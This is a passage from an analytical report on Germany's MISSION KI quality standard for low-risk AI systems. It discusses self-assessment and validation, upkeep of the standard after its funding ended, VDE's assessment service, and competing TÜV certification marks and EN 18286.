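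Evidence helps much less with the protection needs, because these are judgements about what could go wrong. A provider cannot use logs to prove that a leak of purchase histories would do only moderate harm. Yet the needs can affect the result more than any single grade, since they set the minimum and can remove whole dimensions. The standard restricts the provider by defining when a dimension may drop out, and reliability never can. A firm could still honestly underrate the harm because it believes in its product and has never met a customer whom the product hurt.

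Technical tests are a better safeguard against wishful thinking, at least for properties that software can measure, but their results depend on the test data. A provider that tests its recommender only on regular customers will usually get a better result than one that includes new customers. Heß's 2024 concept for automated testing, presented on the DKE slides, combined the test tools with standardised test data, which would have made it harder to choose easy cases. The OECD's description of the finished portal mentions a collection of tools but no standardised data.

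An outside validator could question the needs, the grades and the choice of tests. But validation is optional, and the firms that most need it have the least reason to pay for it. A customer can give them a reason by requiring validation in the contract, or can prefer a product with an external test mark, such as the one TÜV SÜD offers for low-risk AI.

The main argument for leaving validation optional is cost. If validation were mandatory, a small firm that could not afford an audit would probably do no assessment at all, and its systems are by definition below the high-risk threshold. The AI Act itself lets the providers of most systems on its list of high-risk purposes check their own conformity. However, authorities can demand those providers' documents and fine them. Nobody has comparable powers over a firm that rates itself too generously under the MISSION KI standard.

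The cost argument is convincing when a firm uses the standard to find faults in its own product, because a firm that cheats then mainly misleads itself. The argument is weaker when the firm uses the pass to win a contract. A customer should treat a pass without outside validation as the firm's own statement, and read the protection needs and the reasons for them before the grades. In the invented case, the drugstore should look first at how sensitive the firm rated its shoppers' purchases.

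## Use and upkeep of the standard in 2026

The partners had finished the standard and its test portal by the time federal funding ended in December 2025, but it is unclear who has maintained them since. In January 2026, the OECD's catalogue entry named no organisation that had taken over from acatech. A separate OECD list of national AI policies still showed MISSION KI as "Active" in June 2026, but OECD staff had last updated that entry on 25 December 2025. The entry also gives the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport as the responsible body, although another ministry had taken over digital policy earlier in 2025. The "Active" status is therefore probably out of date and doesn't show that work has continued.

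### Maintenance of the standard and the portal

There is no sign of a revised version. VDE was still offering assessments against the standard on 4 March 2026 and did not mention a new edition. The latest evidence on the portal's code is from January, when the OECD described it as available on GitHub. That does not show whether anyone still repairs the code or adds test tools. In May 2026, half a year after the standard was published, Fraunhofer IAIS still said it was helping to develop the standard.

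Without upkeep, some parts of the standard would become outdated sooner than others. Whether a provider has documented its training data will remain a useful question for years. But a tool that tests a chatbot with known attacks can be out of date within months, because people keep finding new ones.

Open-source code can remain usable after the project that funded it ends, since anyone with the skills can repair it. But if nobody decides which version is official, two firms could use different modified versions of the portal and both report a pass under the MISSION KI standard. A customer comparing their reports would have to ask which version each firm used.

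Fraunhofer IAIS's *KI-Qualität made in NRW* (2026), a press release of 7 December, announced a new edition of the assessment catalogue, one of the standard's three sources. The new edition relates the catalogue's criteria to the requirements of the AI Act as adopted and draws on trials with companies from several industries. Poretschkin, who heads the institute's department for AI assessments, said that AI systems now plan and act on their own, which creates new problems for the people who test them.

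Providers of low-risk systems face this problem too. A shop's chatbot that once only answered questions may now be able to cancel orders and issue refunds, so a mistake costs money immediately. The MISSION KI catalogue could adopt lessons from the new Fraunhofer edition, but someone would have to revise the catalogue and publish the new version.

### VDE's assessment service

VDE has continued to work with the standard more visibly than the other four partners. The service it advertised on 10 February 2026 has four steps: describing the use case, analysing the protection needs, assessing the system's quality and writing a report. It starts with a workshop in which VDE's consultants explain the standard, discuss the customer's system and prepare the analysis and the assessment. The work then alternates between VDE and the customer, who document the results together at the end.

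The customer receives an assessment report that it can show to its own customers. VDE does not mention a mark or a certificate. It offers a free 30-minute first consultation but does not publish a price for the rest of the service.

VDE's four steps leave out two parts of the published procedure, validating the findings and monitoring whether the result still holds. VDE may cover both in practice. If not, the customer has to arrange any outside validation and notice when a change to the system has made the report invalid.

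VDE helped write the standard and now sells advice on it. This benefits customers, because few consultants will know better what a vaguely worded criterion was supposed to mean. But VDE could hardly count as an independent validator for these customers, since it would be checking an assessment it had helped produce. A buyer who sees VDE's name on a report should therefore ask whether VDE advised the provider or checked its work.

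VDE also advertises lower liability risks for manufacturers but doesn't explain how the standard would reduce them. A manufacturer could use the report in a dispute to show that it had looked for faults and dealt with them. But the report may also record residual risks that the manufacturer knew about and accepted, which an injured customer's lawyer could use as evidence against it.

The other partners' offers are less closely tied to the standard. Fraunhofer IAIS sells AI assessments more generally. AI Quality & Testing Hub held a free webinar in February 2026, *KI-Systeme prüfen*, on how to verify technically that an AI system meets requirements. TÜV AI.Lab has developed its own certification programme. It is unclear whether PwC Germany sells assessments under the standard.

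### Evidence of use

No named company is known to have completed an assessment under the published standard. The OECD's catalogue listed no use cases on 30 January 2026, but this is weak evidence that the standard was unused, because it was only two months old and the catalogue relies on users to submit their experiences. VDE's pages from February and March name no customers either.

Companies may be using the standard without outsiders knowing, because a firm can do the assessment itself, fix the problems it finds and keep the report private. This would be a good use for a start-up that mainly wants a better product, but a buyer would not learn from it whether other customers accept such reports or whether firms with similar products get similar grades.

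Public tenders that require the standard would be better evidence of demand. VDE had hoped the standard would be used in public tenders, but neither VDE nor the OECD cites one that requires it. One such tender could increase the standard's use more than further advertising, because any supplier that wanted the contract would have to do the assessment.

A guide published in July 2026 suggests that the standard had not yet become an obvious reference for small organisations. The data protection authority of the state of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern (LfDI MV) wrote *Datenschutzkonformer und digital-souveräner Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz mit beschränktem oder minimalem Risiko* (2026) for small public bodies and companies that use AI below the high-risk threshold. According to the authority, most existing guides deal with high-risk systems and are needlessly complex for everyone else, and it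 wanted to fill that gap. MISSION KI had set out to serve much the same small companies eight months earlier. The evidence is weak, though, since the guide is about using AI lawfully and the standard is about testing a product.

### Other marks for low-risk systems

Providers that want an outside assessment have other options. The best known come from the TÜV companies, separate German testing firms that share a name. One of them, TÜV SÜD, offers a test mark for low-risk AI. Quality Digest's *New TÜV SÜD Test Mark for Low-Risk AI* (2025) reported the launch in August 2025, before MISSION KI presented its standard.

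TÜV Saarland's seal *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* ("tested AI application") is not limited to low-risk systems. A third offer will be a joint certificate from the TÜV companies. In September 2026, TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI* announced it for the end of the year. By late November, the association had moved the start of regular operation to 2027, according to its *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*.

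| Offer | Who tests | Against what | What the provider gets if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISSION KI standard | The provider, with optional outside validation | One catalogue with six quality dimensions | A report, but no mark |
| Test mark for low-risk AI | TÜV SÜD | A separate test programme for each type of application | A test mark |
| Geprüfte KI-Anwendung | TÜV Saarland | Its own requirements, modelled on ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act | A report, a certificate and a seal |
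| AI Core Check, from 2027 | The TÜV companies | Joint TÜV criteria for basic quality and safety | A certificate |

Austria has similar offers. Know Center's *Trustworthy AI Informationsflyer* (2026) describes a seal that the research centre awards for AI tools, services, systems and models. In September 2026, TÜV AUSTRIA's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* advertised independent certification that companies could already buy under the name TRUSTIFAI.

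TÜV SÜD's test programmes can go into more detail than a general catalogue because each covers one kind of product. The first were for software that reduces energy waste in automatic sliding doors and for driverless transport vehicles in warehouses and factories. Depending on the product, the tests cover energy efficiency, robustness, data processing and functional safety. But the same mark can stand for different tests on a door and on a vehicle. A firm with a product recommender would also have to find out whether TÜV SÜD has a suitable programme.

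TÜV Saarland looks more closely at the company behind the system. Its public requirements of October 2025 cover seven areas. The provider needs, among other things, a written AI policy, clear responsibilities, staff with the necessary skills and an assessment of the risks to the people affected. It must also have procedures for testing the system and prove that it processes personal data lawfully. But the public requirements set no performance target and, unlike MISSION KI's catalogue, have no separate area for attacks on the AI. An independent test can therefore be more credible than a self-assessment but cover less of what a particular customer cares about.

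The AI Core Check is the closest competitor to the MISSION KI standard because it is also meant for systems outside the high-risk class. Hesse (2026) reports in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* that it is one of three certificates that companies will be able to choose independently. For the second, AI Risk Coverage, testers use documents and site visits to check how the provider limits the risks of a specific use. For the third, AI Assurance, they also test selected properties of the system, such as how it handles unexpected inputs. Hesse mentions such tests only for AI Assurance, so an AI Core Check certificate may not be evidence that anyone outside the company has tried out the system.

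TÜV AI.Lab, one of the standard's five authors, developed all three certificates. Hesse does not say whether the core check uses MISSION KI's criteria. If it does, a small firm could use the standalone self-assessment as preparation and pay for a certificate only when a customer insists on one. Otherwise, it may have to prepare much of its evidence twice.

The TÜV programme has named the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege as participants in its trials. The testers' experience with them is supposed to shape the final criteria. Prospective customers can ask these participants about the trials, though their participation does not prove that the certificates are reliable.

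The TÜV companies can also cite public trust when selling their services. In a forsa survey of 1,009 people for the TÜV association, 55% said they would most trust independent testing organisations to check the safety of AI, and 6% chose the manufacturers. The association's members sell such checks, so it had an interest in this result. The respondents were also members of the general public, whereas a MISSION KI report is mainly meant for business customers. Even so, a firm that wants to impress consumers will probably benefit more from a familiar mark than from its own report.

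### EN 18286 and the delay to the AI Act

A small company could also confuse the MISSION KI standard with EN 18286, the European quality management standard for the AI Act. CEN's *EN 18286* (2026) sets requirements for organisations, mainly providers of high-risk systems, whereas the MISSION KI standard is used to assess a single low-risk system. DIN (2026), Germany's national standards body, sells the German edition of EN 18286 from 149.80 euros.

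"Quality" also has a different meaning in each of the two standards. In the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, it means compliance with all the AI Act requirements that apply to the provider, so a firm that sells only a product recommender has almost nothing to manage, because the Act sets no requirements for its product. Under the MISSION KI standard, the same firm must still produce evidence that the recommender works.

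EN 18286 could help a firm keep a MISSION KI result valid. The draft standard has sections on suppliers, changes to AI systems and monitoring after sale. A chatbot provider with good procedures in these areas is more likely to notice that its supplier has replaced the underlying language model. But a certificate for those procedures would not show that the chatbot's answers are correct.

As of June 2026, the EU had not yet given EN 18286 the status of a harmonised standard for the AI Act, so following it did not create a presumption of conformity. On 19 November 2025, a week before VDE announced the MISSION KI standard, the European Commission's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2025) proposed simplifying how the Act takes effect. The amendment of May 2026 then postponed the high-risk requirements, giving providers of high-risk systems more time to wait for a harmonised standard.

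The postponement does not change which systems are high-risk. Software that sorts job applicants is still high-risk, even though its provider now has until December 2027 to comply. In the meantime, the provider could use the MISSION KI catalogue to look for weaknesses, but not to show compliance.

The delay makes little difference to a firm whose product stays below the high-risk threshold, such as a shoe recommender, because the postponed requirements will not apply to it in 2027 either. VDE advertises the standard partly as preparation for future regulation, which is a stronger argument for a firm that plans to move into a high-risk use, for example by adapting its recommender to rank job applicants. Such a firm could reuse some of its records on data and testing, but it would need a new protection needs analysis and would have to meet the Act's own requirements. The later deadline gives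 it more time to prepare, so it has less reason to start now.
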